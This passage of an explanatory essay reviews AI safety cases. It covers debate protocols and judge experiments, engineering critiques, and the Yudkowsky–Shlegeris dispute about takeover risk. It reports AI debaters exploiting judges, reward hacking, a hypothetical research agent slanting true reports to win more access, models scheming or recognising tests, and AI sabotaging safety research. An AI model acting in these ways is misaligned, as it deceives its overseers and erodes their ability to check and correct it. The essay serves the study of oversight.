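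Suppose a claim is true if most studies support it. If two-thirds of them do, reversing the majority means overturning a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, overturning any one of those is enough, so ρ is 50.

If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. The sketch therefore treats stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. This is reasonable as long as people treat a rejection as "no answer". It would be dangerous to treat the rejection of "this code has a hidden flaw" as evidence that the code is fine.

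Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability incorrectly in an earlier version of their paper, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of them later found and fixed the error. A safety case that cited that version would have relied on a faulty proof, so people writing safety cases would benefit from asking for computer-checked proofs.

#### A guarantee for each question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a better protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, he picks one part of the argument at random, with suitably chosen probabilities, and they then debate that part.

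In the example where two-thirds of the studies support the claim, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false part if Alice is lying. Over five levels of debate, his chance of picking a false part at every level is at least 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024. With about 5,000 repetitions, he would catch the lie more than 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean examining 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, claims.

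The new guarantee holds for each question, rather than on average over many questions as the older one did, which let a system be dishonest on the few that mattered most. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Both features make the second claim in the sketch easier to defend.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can only query. Handling less stable arguments will therefore require knowing more about how people judge.

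### Judges who make the same mistake every time

Random mistakes by judges should even out over training, but a debater can learn to exploit systematic mistakes. The sketch also uses an AI to imitate the human judges, and that AI might misrepresent them. A debater might also define a word differently in two branches of an argument. A judge who sees only one branch wouldn't notice, and prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this.

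Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on unfamiliar scientific topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, and non-experts chose between them. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer instead, accuracy didn't improve.

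This is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic, which made the task harder. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. None of the AI judges had been trained to imitate human judges, so these results are only indirect evidence about the sketch.

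The debaters in this experiment weren't trained to win either. Carro and colleagues describe two other experiments from 2026 that did use debate for training. In one, training with a weaker AI judge made the debaters more accurate at mathematics, but they also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate led to less reward hacking (cheating to get a higher score) than a standard training method did.

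Developers may at least be able to have experts judge debates. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge needs to inspect very few bits of a debate's transcript to reach the right answer. A company could then have experts spend hours on one decisive step instead of minutes on each of a thousand steps.

### True answers with a hidden aim

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that there are usually many correct arguments for a correct answer, so a debater can choose among them to serve some other purpose. Even a perfect judge of truth might miss this. For example, a research agent could always recommend sound experiments but favour those that make people trust AI agents with more access.

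Holland and colleagues studied a debate protocol in which each report only has to be accurate within a small margin. A debater can slant its reports within that margin and still win. Each slant conveys very little about the hidden subject, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The researchers propose having the opponent look for slants that persist over several rounds, which would reduce this information but not eliminate it.

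The sketch anticipates something similar, warning that debate might miss statements that are true but subtly misleading. It lists the step from honesty to safe behaviour as an open problem.

Other truths may be difficult to debate at all. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI's main advantage over people may be the facts it has learned, more than its computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve very hard computational problems, probably because it has learned regularities in real proteins. An AI with such knowledge might pick the right experiment to run but be unable to break its reasons into steps a person can check.

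The sketch concludes that its argument is not strong with current techniques. It argues that low-stakes settings are still useful, because an early research agent could work there on making later systems safe. For high-stakes settings, the hope is to have the agent propose many actions and use debate to reject bad ones before the agent acts.

### What safety engineers find missing

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) criticises AI researchers' whole approach to safety cases, arguing that they borrowed the name from industries such as nuclear power without borrowing enough of the method. Engineers start a safety case at the design stage and continue it until the system is retired, but most AI safety cases address only whether a finished model is safe to deploy.

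They use aircraft engines as a comparison. An engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it passed its final tests. They think AI developers too often argue that a model is safe because they couldn't find anything wrong with it.

They also object to a proposal by Clymer and colleagues that outside experts write "risk cases" for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. Haddon-Cave had meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. This history makes the name confusing, but it is a weak reason not to have independent experts argue that a system is dangerous.

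Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has complained that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and said that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks from the start of development.

Their own case study starts from the claim that an advanced AI system does not lead to catastrophe. It covers two hazards: a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and one that can help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument for each addresses development, deployment and the period after deployment. For the weapons hazard, developers would first consider what dangerous material is in the training data. They would then train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further safeguards, and name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

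Records of how a company trained a model are valuable because the finished model can't change its past behaviour to suit the reviewer. However, the case study by Feakins and colleagues is a basic illustration, and some of its evidence is weak. It mentions a training method that cut scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%, but a model that had merely learned to recognise the tests could produce the same figures.

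Their criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which rests mainly on how the developer trains the system and keeps training it during use. The sketch lacks a way to get the evidence it needs, and a longer hazard log wouldn't provide one.

### Could anyone write an adequate case?

Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies will write strong safety cases for AI that outperforms top human experts, at least if it arrives within a few years. To show that such an AI adds less than a 0.25% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad, a company would probably need security at RAND's highest level, because thieves could run a stolen model without any safeguards. That level is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, and reaching it in four years would be very difficult without crippling the company's work.

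The company also has to address scheming. Even if the evidence is favorable and experts put the chance of scheming at 3%, other arguments would have to reduce the remaining risk twelvefold.

Earlier AI systems could help with the research. A year with AI that triples the pace of safety work and another with AI that multiplies it by ten would add 11 years of progress. If delays waste half of that, five or six years are left. Most of the gain comes from the second AI, which might sabotage the work and so needs a strong safety case itself.

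A company that stopped until it had solved these problems would fall behind its rivals, and a relatively careful company might reasonably decide that it can do more good by continuing. So the doubters would rather see honest estimates of risk, which are useful even when the risk is high. A company could start to change their minds by publishing its standard for an adequate safety case, promising to stop if it can't meet that standard, and letting someone else decide whether it has. It would also have to demonstrate the security and provide much stronger evidence about scheming.

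#### The dragon

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a careful company couldn't write an adequate safety case with current methods. In their book, as quoted by Lawfare, they argue that training an AI to be nice "and hoping" won't make it do what its developers intend.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) explains why tests wouldn't establish that such a system is safe. You can't learn whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Similarly, an AI's good behaviour when it can't take over doesn't show what it would do if it could.

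In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky compares AI to a dragon that someone is raising in a city. Even if the dragon grows slowly and the owner learns a lot from it as a baby, those lessons have to work the first time on an adult that can burn the city down.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agrees that the two situations differ but says this alone doesn't show the lessons will fail. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though the two places differ. He wants to know which differences matter and why.

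MIRI's very demanding standard for evidence is a scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves. MIRI can imagine a theory that predicts, from an AI's behaviour in training, what the AI will do once it has a real chance to take over. But it says nobody could fully test such a theory before relying on it. Even consistently good behaviour in tests would not meet MIRI's standard.

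#### One step at a time

Shlegeris instead proposes learning from each system before building a slightly stronger one. He points out that AIs may start wanting to take over at a much lower or much higher level of ability than they would need to succeed. If the level is much lower, researchers can study the problem and test remedies while failures are survivable. If it is much higher, people will first have very capable AIs that aren't plotting against them and can help.

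He thinks that if researchers had repeatedly made their methods work on weaker models, those methods would be fairly likely to work on models with ten times as much effective computing power. Each safety case would then need to cover only the next step. He doesn't expect companies to be this careful, and the argument is weaker if the two thresholds are close together.

Yudkowsky gives a hypothetical example in which 24 things change between the last safe system and the first dangerous one. Researchers notice 12 of the changes early and correctly anticipate six more, but they miss the other six. Two-thirds of their safety measures still work after those six changes, but the rest fail and everyone dies.

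Another commenter objects that a good design wouldn't need every measure to work. Suppose there are six measures, each with an independent two-thirds chance of working. If all six must work, the chance of safety is (2/3)^6, or about 9%. If any one is enough, it is 1 − (1/3)^6, or 99.9%. The second figure is much too optimistic if one surprise can defeat several measures, and a capable adversary would try to make that happen.

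Shlegeris says he would change his mind and expect surprises at every step if each tenfold increase in computing power brought strange new behaviour that researchers couldn't find in weaker models even when they went back and looked. He thinks few such cases have turned up so far. Yudkowsky rejects this test because a warning that researchers could have found but didn't would not have saved anyone. He would instead count the failures that researchers didn't predict.

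A company could collect both kinds of evidence by writing down, before it trains each model, how it expects its safety methods to fail. Afterwards it could count the failures it hadn't predicted and check how many it could have found in the previous model.
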